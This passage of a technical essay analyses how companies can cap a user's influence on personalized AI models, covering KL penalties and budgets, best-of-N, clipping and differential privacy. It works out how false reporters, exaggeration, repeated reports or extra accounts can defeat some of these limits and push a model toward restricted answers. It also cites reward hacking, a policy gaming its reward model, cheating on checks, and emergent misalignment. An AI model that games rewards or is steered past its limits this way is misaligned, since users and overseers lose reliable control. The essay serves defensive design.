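For a restricted request, clipping the log ratio can remove most of the KL penalty's protection. With a reward gap of 3 and β = 0.5, a policy that always gives the restricted answer has a log ratio of 6.9 and an exact penalty of 0.5 × 6.9 = 3.45. This exceeds the reward gain of 3, and the optimal policy gives the answer 29% of the time. If the system clips the log ratio at 2, the penalty for always giving the answer falls to 1, and doing so becomes the best policy.

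Average divergence is still a useful measure of ordinary side effects. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the divergence on a new task's prompts predicted how much of its earlier tasks a model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. Those models were learning ordinary tasks, though, and nobody was trying to concentrate the change on one kind of request. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that KL control does not guarantee safety when prompts differ from those in training.

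### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Engineers originally added the penalty to guard against mistakes in the reward model, which is most reliable on text like the base policy's. Personal reward models make mistakes too. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that learned to follow its answer with a short note mentioning the user's traits. The note raised the score considerably but barely improved the response. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty helps.

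*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for some kinds of error a KL penalty cannot guarantee a good result. It treats the learned reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X. Its main assumption is that U has a heavy tail under the base policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The reward must also have a finite mean and depend only on the finished text. Under these assumptions, for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

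The proof constructs such a policy by making extremely high-scoring responses slightly more common. Suppose a response from the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Higher thresholds can make the divergence as small as desired.

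If the true utility has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change average utility. The policy therefore gets an enormous reward from the error while being no more useful than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error and the utility are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then lowering β toward zero makes average utility grow without limit.

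The negative theorem proves that bad policies exist but leaves open whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence will more often grow together under an ordinary penalty. They also tested two open reward models and found reward distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences that one of the models scored highly. The best sequence was so improbable under the base model that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both models are from 2024 or earlier and were trained on general preferences, so these tests are weak evidence about a reward model fitted to one person's reports.

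The theorem doesn't apply to bounded personal rewards. If rewards lie in a range of length R, Pinsker's inequality implies that raising the average reward by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least 2(Δ/R)² nats from the base policy. Gaining half of the range requires at least 0.5 nats, so no policy can gain a large reward with almost no divergence. In the running example, the reward is the user's weight times the bluntness of the response. Exaggeration rescales this reward but can't give it a heavy tail unless bluntness has one.

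The bound must apply to each response's score. Limiting only the average reward, for example by passing it through a logistic function, leaves the heavy tail in place, and Kwa and colleagues show that near-optimal policies are then no more useful than the base policy. However, training on clipped scores doesn't teach the policy to distinguish between responses beyond the cutoff.

But avoiding this theorem's conclusion does little to prevent an answer to the restricted request. A bound of 5 would still permit the reward gap of 5 that produced a 96% chance of an answer. The positive theorem doesn't help much either, because a false reporter chooses where the error goes, so the error is not independent of what the company cares about. The reward may also be correct. Users can prefer harmful responses, as *Suan* (2026) points out, and an accurate model of such a user's preferences would score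 the restricted answer highly.

### A budget instead of a price

Under a KL budget, the policy maximizes reward subject to a maximum divergence from the base policy. The best policy has the same exponential form as before, but β is now whatever value makes the divergence equal the budget. If a user multiplies every reward by ten, β also rises tenfold, so the policy stays the same. This scale invariance alone does not make the budget strategyproof.

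To find the highest probability that a budget allows on a single prompt, we set the KL formula above equal to the budget and solve for q. For the restricted request, a budget of 0.01 nats allows at most 0.8%, 0.1 nats allows 3.7%, 0.5 nats allows 13% and 1 nat allows 22%. These limits hold for any reward the user could produce.

This protection disappears if the budget applies to the average over prompts. Always giving the restricted answer produces a divergence of 6.9 nats on each relevant prompt, but only 0.069 on average if those prompts are 1% of traffic, so an average budget of 0.1 nats would allow it. This is especially easy for a false reporter with no real views on tone to exploit, because diverging on other prompts would do little to raise the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that engineers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which approximates an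 average budget.

Ignoring scale also discards information about how strongly someone feels. A person who slightly prefers blunt responses and a person who can't stand any other kind receive the same adaptation if bluntness is all either of them cares about. Under a budget of 0.1 nats, a style that the base policy uses half the time rises to 72% for both.

### Choosing the best of N base samples

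A company can also leave the policy's weights alone, draw N responses from the base policy and show the user the one that the personal reward model scores highest. This method, best-of-N sampling, has a limit that is easy to derive. The user can receive the restricted answer only if at least one of the N samples contains it, so its probability is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ N · p.

Best-of-N sampling can raise a response's probability at most N-fold, whether the reward comes from an honest user, a manipulator or a faulty reward model. With N = 16, the probability of the restricted request stays at or below 1.6%. This bound follows from the exact distribution of the selected response, which Beirami and colleagues derive.

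Beirami and colleagues also corrected a widely used formula, which put the divergence of best-of-N from the base policy at log N − (N − 1)/N. They prove that this is only an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. For N = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. A KL budget of that size on the restricted prompt would let the policy give the rare response a probability of 36%, so best-of-16 protects this request far better. The budget allows all of the divergence to come from one rare response, whereas best-of-N limits how much the probability of each response can increase.

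The bound applies to each reply the user sees, so the risk grows with repeated requests. After 100 requests with N = 16, the system has drawn 1,600 base samples, and the chance of at least one restricted answer can reach 80%. N also has to stay small, although the highest reward among the samples rises with N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) shows that with an imperfect reward model, the real quality of the chosen response eventually falls as N grows. In one of its experiments on school math problems, increasing N kept raising the reward while accuracy rose and then declined.

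They propose a sampling method based on a different penalty, the χ² divergence, which averages squared probability ratios and so charges much more for making a rare response common. Its effect is clearest in the optimal policy. If the penalty is β/2 times the base policy's average of (π/π₀)², setting the derivative to zero gives

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) = 1 + (r(x, y) − r̄)/β,

where r̄ is the base policy's average reward on the prompt. (If this is negative for some responses, the policy drops them and lowers every remaining ratio by the same amount, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.) The ratio now grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. Huang and colleagues prove that their method achieves the best possible guarantee in their setting and, unlike best-of-N, doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows.

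The table compares the four limits. Its middle columns give the probability of the restricted answer as the user inflates the reward gap, and the last column gives the probability of a harmless style that the base policy uses half the time.

| Limit | Restricted, gap 1 | Restricted, gap 5 | Restricted, gap 50 | Common style, gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.7% | 96% | over 99.9% | 88% |
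| KL budget of 0.1 nats on the prompt | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 72% |
| Best of 16 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | over 99.9% |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 10% | 100% |

Best-of-16 and the χ² penalty do well in this table because the harmless style is common and the restricted answer is rare. They would similarly restrict a harmless style that was rare. If the base policy uses a style 1% of the time, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 15%, however much the user wants it.

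### Results from trained models

The formulas describe ideal optimization, and trained models can behave differently. In an early test with personal preferences, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (*BAPO*, 2024) used DPO to adapt Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to ten separate preferences. Six were about style (such as concise or friendly answers) and four were about subject area (such as business or literature). DPO's β is supposed to keep the policy near the base policy. They then tested whether the model was still helpful, harmless and honest.

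After training on the style preferences, the average harmlessness score fell from 89.7 to 87.9 and the honesty score from 80.3 to 76.0. After training on the subject preferences, harmlessness rose to 91.8 and honesty barely changed. The scores varied by about five points between style preferences, so the small average drop in harmlessness is weak evidence of damage. It is clearer that the effect depends on the preference. Friendliness notably reduced honesty, and the same β did not prevent this.

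Lee, Jeong and colleagues' explanation is that DPO compares the two policies only on the chosen and rejected responses in the training data. The model's original answer to the prompt is usually neither, and its probability fell during training. They added a penalty that applies whenever the adapted model gives the original answer a lower probability than the base policy did. On the style preferences, this brought honesty back to 80.6 but left harmlessness at 87.9. None of the preferences came from someone trying to manipulate the model, so the study is about side effects of good-faith personalization.

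A more recent test comes closer to the false reporter. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, consider a customer who fine-tunes a company's model on harmful examples. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves far outside the subject of the examples. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on subtly harmful answers in four areas, with and without a KL penalty toward the original model. Another language model then judged the trained models' answers to general questions and to new questions from the training area.

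| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Same area, no penalty | Same area, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The percentages are shares of misaligned answers, each from a single training run. The penalty removed at least 90% of the misbehavior on general questions, but only 31% to 62% in the area that the customer trained on. Even with the penalty, the customer's training raised the share of answers with harmful medical advice from 0.2% to 36%. This pattern agrees with the formula, although supervised fine-tuning is not the same as maximizing a reward. A KL penalty works well against changes that the data do not directly train, but much less well against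 the change that a user is trying to cause.

Kaczér and colleagues also measured how the penalty affects harmless tasks. They taught a model arithmetic with swapped symbols, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached only 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language the model knew poorly, accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. In a reinforcement learning test on math problems, the penalty lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%. The penalty therefore severely limited learning when the user wanted the opposite of the model's habits, but did little or no harm when the user wanted it to learn something new that did not conflict with them.

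The KL penalty also restrains useful learning, so some researchers look for ways to do without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward policies for which the reward model stays accurate, instead of holding the policy near its starting point. How well the penalty works also depends on the quality of the base policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied models that can pass an automatic check either by solving a problem or by cheating. In one setting where training had already made cheating less common, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 pulled the model back to its original mix of solving and cheating, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

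## How do caps on reports, deviations and updates set a ceiling?

I_own has no fixed limit under a hierarchical prior or a KL penalty, because a user can overcome a stronger pull toward population preferences with larger reports or more of them. An influence cap sets a limit directly. Engineers can cap the number of reports, the effect of each report, the fitted deviation or the updates during training, and a determined user can try to get around each cap in a different way.

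### Counting only some reports

Suppose that at most m of a user's reports count. The shrinkage weight then never exceeds m/(m + k). If no report can differ from μ by more than B, it follows that

I_own = B · m/(m + k).

With k = 10 and a limit of 20 reports, w is at most 2/3, so on a rating scale from −3 to 3 the model can move at most 2 from the population value. Submitting the same rating a thousand times has the same effect as submitting it twenty times.

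Ratings need limits on both the number of reports and their size, because on an unbounded scale a single large enough report can move the estimate any distance. For choices between two responses, a limit on the number is enough. Twenty unanimous choices between responses one unit apart move the estimate to 2.13, and twenty choices cannot move it past 2.4, however far apart the responses in each pair are.

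The company also has to decide which twenty reports count. If it keeps the earliest, the model won't reflect later changes in the user's tastes. If it keeps the latest, a user can behave normally for a year and then replace the whole record in an afternoon, though the ceiling of 2 still holds. A better rule for ratings is to average everything the user has sent and cap only the weight of that average. This keeps the same ceiling and makes the estimate steadier. With a noise variance of 10, the estimate's standard error falls from 0.47 with twenty ratings to 0.09 with 500 ratings at the same weight.

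The honest outlier has a true weight of 2 but gets an expected estimate of 1.33 under either rule, and can never reach 2 by reporting truthfully.

A monthly limit is much weaker than a total limit. Twenty reports a month add up to 240 in a year, which raises w to 0.96 and the ceiling to 2.88.

### Limiting what one report can do

The squared loss causes the trouble with unbounded ratings, because a report pulls harder the further it lies from the current estimate. A robust loss weakens that pull. The best-known example, the Huber loss, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With a threshold of 1, an error r costs

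h(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ 1, and |r| − 1/2 otherwise.

The slope of h(r) is r, limited to the range −1 to 1. For a single report x, with μ = 0 and all variances equal to 1, the estimate under squared loss minimizes (x − θ)²/2 + θ²/2, so it is x/2. Under Huber loss, it minimizes h(x − θ) + θ²/2. The report pulls the estimate up with a force of at most 1, and the prior pulls it back with a force of θ. The estimate is therefore x/2 for reports up to 2 and 1 for larger reports.

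| Report | Squared loss | Huber loss, threshold 1 | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.05 |

The last column replaces the normal distribution of errors with a Student t distribution (four degrees of freedom, scale 1), which makes very large errors much more likely. The most probable weight then satisfies θ = 5r/(4 + r²), where r = x − θ. A report of 10 now moves the model less than a report of 3 does, and a report of 100 hardly moves it, because the t distribution makes a large error the likely explanation for such an extreme report.

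Statisticians have studied this effect as a conflict between prior and data. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the idea to de Finetti in 1961 and credit Dawid with the first precise conditions, in 1973. When two sources of information disagree strongly, how fast the tails of their probability distributions fall off determines which one prevails. The tails of a normal distribution fall off so fast that distant values are practically impossible, while a t distribution can accommodate them because its tails fall off only as a power of the distance.

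Andrade and O'Hagan measure how heavy a tail is by its credence, the power at which the tail decays. A t distribution with four degrees of freedom has a credence of 5, and a normal distribution has infinite credence. They prove that if the errors have a heavy tail and the prior's tail is sufficiently lighter, the posterior returns to the prior as the observation goes to infinity, so the model approaches where it would have been without the report. The error density must also be continuous and positive, with tails that fall smoothly.

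The Huber loss corresponds to errors with exponential tails, which lie between these cases. Andrade and O'Hagan note that the double-exponential distribution, which has tails of the same form, limits an outlier's influence but never removes it. The column of ones in the table shows the same behavior.

When the prior and the report errors are both normal, the estimate is a compromise between the report and the population mean. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, object that this compromise may agree with neither source. For example, a report of 10 and a population centered on 0 give an estimate of 5, which fits neither a sincere user nor an insincere one. A heavy tail on one of the two distributions makes the estimate favor one source when they conflict, and the designer chooses which in advance. With a t prior and normal errors, the same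 report of 10 gives an estimate of 9.5, which suits an honest user with extreme tastes. A penalty on the absolute value of the deviation has a similar but milder effect. To resist manipulation, the designer has to put the heavy tail on the report errors instead.

One way a manipulator can get around a robust loss is to exaggerate less. Under the t distribution, a single report has the most pull when it differs from the estimate by 2, so the most effective lie is a report of 3.25, which moves the estimate to 1.25. No single report can move the estimate that far under the Huber loss.

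Repetition is the more serious one. Credences add up when observations agree, and Andrade and O'Hagan conclude that when two groups of information conflict, the group with the larger total credence prevails. This is sensible for independent measurements, but one user can write all the reports in a group. By repeating a wild claim, the user can make it look like a fact about them rather than an error. Ten reports of 10 move the estimate to about 9.1 under all three losses in the table.

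A robust loss therefore needs a limit on the number of reports too. If n reports have noise variance σ² and the Huber threshold is c, their combined pull is at most nc/σ², against a pull of (θ − μ)/τ² from the prior, so

|θ̂_u − μ| ≤ nc/k.

With k = 10, a threshold of 1 and a limit of 20 reports, the ceiling is again 2, but without a bounded rating scale. However, a noise variance of 10 means that honest ratings are typically off by about 3.2, so a threshold of 1 would reduce the influence of roughly three in four of them. Raising the threshold to 3.2 leaves most honest ratings unaffected but raises the ceiling to 6.4.

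For choices, the Bradley-Terry model already limits the pull of each report, so engineers have less to gain from adding a robust loss.

Outliers are harder to reject when we estimate a spread instead of a center. Andrade and O'Hagan show that heavy tails then remove only part of an outlier's influence. In their example, the data are 1, 2, 2, 4 and a fifth value that grows without limit. Under normal errors, the estimated standard deviation also grows without limit. Under t errors, it levels off at 4.76, compared with 2.69 without the fifth value. A system that learns τ or σ from reports has the same weakness, and both determine how strongly it shrinks users' estimates toward the population.

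### Projecting the personal deviation

It is also possible to ignore how the reports produced an estimate and limit the result. The system fits δ_u by any method, measures its length, and shortens it if it exceeds a radius R:

δ_u becomes δ_u · min(1, R/‖δ_u‖).

This projects the deviation onto a ball of radius R around the population model. I_own is therefore at most R for any loss function and any number or size of reports. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses a ball of this kind in its analysis of reward models, but centers it on zero and uses it to bound estimation error.

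Unlike shrinkage, projection leaves an honest user's fitted deviation unchanged if it lies inside the ball. In the one-feature example, a radius of 2 affects only the 4.6% of people whose weights lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, if the system estimates the weights accurately. The honest outlier's deviation is exactly on the boundary, so projection doesn't change it either.

Capping the length of a user's whole deviation works well for one weight but badly for a thousand. If a user has 1,000 independent weights, each with a population variance of 1, a typical deviation has a length of about √1000, or 31.6, and this length varies very little between people. A cap of 30 would shorten nearly everyone's deviation, and a cap of 34 would shorten almost nobody's. Honest users spread that length over a thousand small differences, but a manipulator can put all 34 units into one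 weight, so the cap leaves any single taste practically unlimited.

A separate cap on each weight closes this gap. A cap of 3 standard deviations would slightly reduce two or three of an average honest user's thousand weights. The ball is still useful, because without it someone could push every weight to 3 and reach a length of 95.

The size of the ball also limits how much the learned reward can change. If two responses differ by a feature vector v, a deviation of length R changes their reward difference by at most R‖v‖. The restricted answer differs from a refusal by one unit of bluntness, so a radius of 2 can shift their reward difference by up to 2. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the probability of the restricted answer can then rise from 0.1% to 5.2%. Even under this ceiling, a false reporter who tries 100 times will almost certainly get the restricted answer at least once.

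The center of the ball must be chosen as carefully as its radius. Suppose a company retrains a user's model every month and requires the new model to lie within 0.5 of the old one. Like a projection, this rule keeps the new model inside a ball, but the ball's center moves with the user's model, which can be 6 units from the population after a year.

### Clipping updates

Gradient descent trains a model in many small steps. At each step, the system computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would improve the fit fastest, and moves the weights along it. Engineers commonly clip gradients by shortening any gradient longer than C to length C. With step size η, no step can then move the weights further than ηC.

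Clipping does almost nothing to limit a user's total influence. With η = 0.01 and C = 1, each step moves the model at most 0.01, but 10,000 steps in the same direction can move it 100 units, which is 100 standard deviations of the population in the running example. Clipping does slow manipulation, since even a movement of 2 units takes at least 200 steps, and a company that monitors its models might notice in that time.

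Adding a pull toward the population turns the speed limit into a ceiling. Let g_t be the direction in which the user's reports push at step t, and let each step be

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + η · clip(g_t) − ηλ(θ_t − μ),

where λ is the strength of the pull. This is the gradient of the squared penalty λ‖θ − μ‖²/2, the same one that a normal prior produces. Write D_t for the distance ‖θ_t − μ‖. Subtracting μ from both sides and applying the triangle inequality gives, as long as ηλ is at most 1,

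D_(t+1) ≤ (1 − ηλ) · D_t + ηC.

If D_t is at most C/λ, the right side is at most (1 − ηλ) · C/λ + ηC, which equals C/λ. So a model that starts at the population value never moves further than C/λ from it. For C = 1 and λ = 0.5, the ceiling is 2, no matter how many steps training runs.

Applying the inequality repeatedly from D_0 = 0 also shows how fast a user can approach the ceiling:

D_T ≤ (C/λ) · (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T).

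A user who pushes as hard as possible in one direction reaches this bound. With η = 0.01, they are at 0.79 after 100 steps, 1.84 after 500 and almost exactly 2 after 10,000. The Huber estimates in the table follow the same rule. Their ceiling is C/λ, which equals 1 because C and λ are both 1.

When reports stop but training continues, the pull toward population preferences halves the model's deviation about every 138 steps. This erases a manipulator's influence, but also the preferences of an honest user who set up their assistant once and saw no reason to keep rating it. A company can prevent this decay by running training steps only when new reports arrive.

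The derivation requires the system to clip the user's gradient before adding the pull, an order that is easy to get wrong in code. Clipping first gives a ceiling of 2. If the system clips the sum instead, a raw gradient of 50 exceeds the pull until the distance reaches 100, where the pull is also 50.

The ceiling also depends on whether the system clips each report's gradient or the user's combined gradient. If it clips each gradient at 1 and adds them up, twenty reports can produce a combined gradient of size 20, which raises the ceiling from 2 to 40. If it averages the user's gradients and clips the average, the user can't raise the ceiling by repeating or exaggerating reports, so clipping per user is the most useful form of the method.

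Finally, the bound assumes plain gradient descent. Many optimizers rescale the gradient after clipping, so a designer who uses one has to rederive the ceiling from the largest step the optimizer can take.

### What private training limits

Per-user clipping is already used in practice for differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any one contributor. In user-level differential privacy, if a training outcome has probability q without any of one person's data, then including all of that person's data gives it probability at most e^ε · q, plus a tiny allowance. Smaller values of ε give stronger privacy.

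*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to cap one user's influence on training. In user-level sampling, each training step draws a random group of users, averages the gradients from a limited number of each user's examples, clips each average at C, sums the results and adds random noise. With M users in the group, one user can shift the average gradient by at most C/M. In example-level sampling, the system first keeps at most G examples per user, then draws examples at random and clips each one's gradient at C. One user can then shift the summed gradient by up to G · C in a single step, so the system has to calibrate the noise to that amount.

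Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, call the limit on examples per user the contribution bound. A lower bound requires less noise but discards more data. For example-level sampling, they found that setting the bound to the median number of examples per user works well. This keeps all the examples from half of users and drops some from the rest. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that keeping more than one example per user often helps, because the benefit of more data can outweigh the harm from more noise.

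Such limits matter for influence as well as privacy. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used about 240,000 Enron emails. The median sender contributed two records and the most prolific contributed 5,049, about 2% of the dataset. A limit of ten records per sender removes more than 99% of the most prolific sender's records and none of the median sender's.

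Their results also suggest how much of the loss in prediction quality comes from the limit on records and how much from the rest of private training. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model and measured its perplexity on other emails, where lower values mean better predictions.

| Records per sender | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 34.3 |
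| 10 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 35.2 |

Without a privacy guarantee, cutting the contribution limit from ten records to five barely affects the model. Adding even the weakest guarantee in the table raises perplexity by about nine points at either limit. A company that cares only about influence could therefore keep the contribution limit and the clipping but leave out the noise. Each person's direct effect at each training step would stay just as small, but the company would lose the formal guarantee, and a small effect early in training could still change how the model responds to everyone else's data later.

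Adding noise does not by itself limit a user's influence. Reversing one choice changes the DPO gradient only along a single line, so the method in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness only along that line. At ε = 1, it pushes the model in the reported direction with probability 73% and in the opposite direction with probability 27%, and it scales the pushes so that their average equals the ordinary DPO update. This hides any single choice, but a thousand false choices still push the model, on average, as hard as they would without privacy. The privacy guarantee covers one choice at a time, and for a person who makes fifty choices it weakens from ε to 50ε.

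Recent work finds that private training still reduces factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on AI topics that its original training data did not cover. With ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims it wrote were correct. With private fine-tuning, the figure fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so training at ε = 8 gave no measurable improvement on these topics. On science topics the loss was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5%.

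Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact has to recur several times before a privately trained model learns it. Their guarantee protects individual passages of 512 tokens, so protecting everything one person wrote would generally require more noise. Even small random changes can harm what a model has already learned, and *DP-SelFT* (2026) tries to reduce this damage by training only selected layers.

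Stronger privacy also makes preference training less effective. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with user-level privacy for 1,800 simulated contributors, each with 50 choices between summaries. They used GPT-4 to judge the resulting policies against the model before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method lost more often than it won. At ε = 8, their own method won 63% of comparisons on a 2-billion-parameter model, up from 39% at ε = 3.

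This method adds less noise by discarding outliers. At each step, it computes every sampled user's average gradient. It keeps users whose gradients are close to those of at least two thirds of the group, drops those close to fewer than half, and randomly keeps or drops the rest. An honest person with unusual preferences may therefore contribute nothing to the shared reward model. If the group is too diverse, the algorithm stops. Chua and colleagues tested a similar algorithm on their own data and concluded that its assumptions may be too restrictive for real users.

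All these guarantees protect the shared model, so they limit I_pop but not I_own. Charles and colleagues also personalized their fine-tuned models to individual users, but they did this after the private training, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. A personal model that satisfied the guarantee with respect to its own user would have to be almost the same whether or not that user had reported anything, which would defeat its purpose. Privacy can also give people less reason to lie about their preferences, but only with respect to the shared model.

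A larger ε also weakens the guarantee. At ε = 1, one person can raise the probability of an outcome from 0.1% to at most about 0.27%. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, so the guarantee alone would allow the same outcome to become almost certain. Any protection a company gets at that level comes mainly from the clipping.

### One person with several accounts

Every cap in this section applies to an account, because the system can identify only accounts. Chua and colleagues treat each email address as a separate user, so a person with two addresses counts as two users.

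With personal models, a user gains little by opening extra accounts. Each account starts at the population value and has the same ceiling, and deviations in separate models do not add up. A second account mainly gives the user a clean record and a new allowance of reports. Extra accounts become more useful if users can import preferences from one account to another and the system applies the imported profile without checking it against the cap.

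For the shared model, the deviations do add up. Suppose that N honest users have an average weight of μ, that the population model is a plain average, and that projection keeps every account within R of μ. Someone who opens A extra accounts and pushes each to the limit moves the average by

A · R/(N + A).

With 10,000 honest users and R = 2, a hundred accounts move the average by 0.02 and a thousand by 0.18. Privacy guarantees also weaken as one person holds more accounts. A guarantee of ε for one account becomes at best 10ε for someone with ten, by a standard result that Chua and colleagues use for groups of records. At ε = 1, the factor limiting that person's effect on any outcome grows from 2.7 to about 22,000.

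Discarding outliers helps against fake accounts that are few and extreme. Zhang and colleagues' method would drop a cluster of distant accounts that made up less than half of the sampled group. It would keep fake accounts that stayed just close enough to the honest majority, and if fake accounts outnumbered honest users, it would start to drop the honest ones.

How well per-account caps work therefore depends on how hard it is to open an account. A company can require payment or a verified identity, or count reports only from accounts with a long history. In the example, a manipulator needs 527 accounts to move the average by 0.1. At $20 each, they would cost about $10,500. With a million honest users instead of 10,000, the same shift would cost over a million dollars.

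## Do these limits remove the incentive to misreport?

A ceiling on influence limits how much a user can change the model by lying, but the user may still gain by lying within that limit. Whether they do depends on what they want. Suppose for now that a user with true weight t wants a personal model whose weight is as close to t as possible. Let r be the average of the user's reports, and assume the user controls it exactly.

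With no limit, the system sets the model θ̂ equal to the user's report r. Users get their ideal model by reporting their true preferences t, and any other report moves the model away from it. They therefore have no reason to misreport, but the system has no protection against users who want restricted behavior.

### Shrinkage rewards exaggeration

Linear shrinkage sets θ̂ = μ + w(r − μ), so a user who honestly reports their ideal t gets a model that is (1 − w)|t − μ| away from it. Unless their tastes are exactly average, they can close this gap by exaggerating their difference from the population by a factor of 1/w. With μ = 0 and w = 1/2, a user with t = 1 gets a model at 0.5 by reporting 1 and a model at 1 by reporting 2, as the exaggerator among the three example users does.

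The same estimate is the most accurate one a system can make without knowing t, but the user knows t and can undo the correction.

Choices between two responses create a weaker incentive. In the running example, a user with weight t makes nσ(t) blunt choices on average if they are honest. For the fitted weight to equal t, the derivative from the section on priors must be zero there, which requires

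(number of blunt choices) − nσ(t) = t/τ².

With τ² = 1, a person whose true weight is 1 needs one more blunt choice than they would honestly make to bring the model's estimate up to 1, whether they make ten choices or a hundred. In a hundred choices, that means 74 instead of 73. The outlier, whose true weight is 2, needs two more, or 90 instead of 88. With only ten choices, the outlier can't reach 2, but always picking the blunter response gives an estimate of 1.63, compared with about 1.17 for honest choices. So new users have the most to gain from exaggerating.

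Exaggeration also distorts the system's estimate of how much tastes vary. Suppose tastes have a variance of 1 and every user sends ten ratings with a noise variance of 10, so w starts at 1/2. If everyone doubles their reports, tastes appear to have a variance of 4, and the system raises w to 0.8. Users then need to exaggerate less, which lowers the apparent variance again. If the noise stays the same size throughout, w settles at about 0.68, with everyone exaggerating by a factor of 1.47.

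The average squared error of people's models is then 0.47, slightly lower than the 0.50 if everyone were honest, because exaggeration makes the signal larger relative to the noise. But a person who reports honestly while the others exaggerate has an average squared error of 0.57.

### The menu argument

In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) apply a simple test from economics for whether a rule is strategyproof to rules that match applicants to institutions. An applicant's menu is every institution they could get by submitting some report, with everyone else's reports held fixed. A rule is strategyproof if and only if each applicant always receives their favorite item on their menu, a theorem that the three credit to Hammond (1979).

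By definition, an applicant can get any item on the menu by submitting some report. If an honest report ever got them an item they liked less than their favorite, they could gain by submitting the report that leads to the favorite. Misreporting can't help an applicant whose honest report always gets them their favorite.

To design a limit that passes this test, a company can fix a set of allowed personal models before looking at a user's reports, then give the user whichever allowed model is best according to those reports. The reports can't change the set, and an honest report selects the user's favorite model from it. Linear shrinkage fails the test. A user can get any possible weight by submitting some report, so the set contains their ideal model, but an honest report selects a different one.

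For a single weight, the simplest menu is an interval around the population value, such as −2 to 2. The system clips the report to this interval, so a report of 3 gives a model with a weight of 2. A person whose true weight is 3 can't get a closer weight by reporting something else, and a person whose true weight is 1 gets 1 by reporting it.

Clipping is strategyproof for any user with single-peaked preferences, meaning that they have one favorite point and like other points less the further they are from it. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) gives a theorem by Moulin that identifies every rule that is strategyproof for these preferences and treats all voters alike. With n voters, each such rule takes the median of their n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, which Moulin called phantom voters. With one user, it takes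 the median of the report and two fixed numbers. If those numbers are −2 and 2, the median is the clipped report.

If the system asks only for a user's favorite point, and reporting it honestly must be optimal for every single-peaked preference, the only possible rule is to clip the report to a fixed interval. The interval can be infinitely wide, which means no limit, or a single point, which means no personalization. The table compares clipping with rules from earlier sections for μ = 0.

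| Rule | True weight 1: honest result | True weight 1: best report | True weight 3: honest result | True weight 3: best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Shrinkage, w = 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
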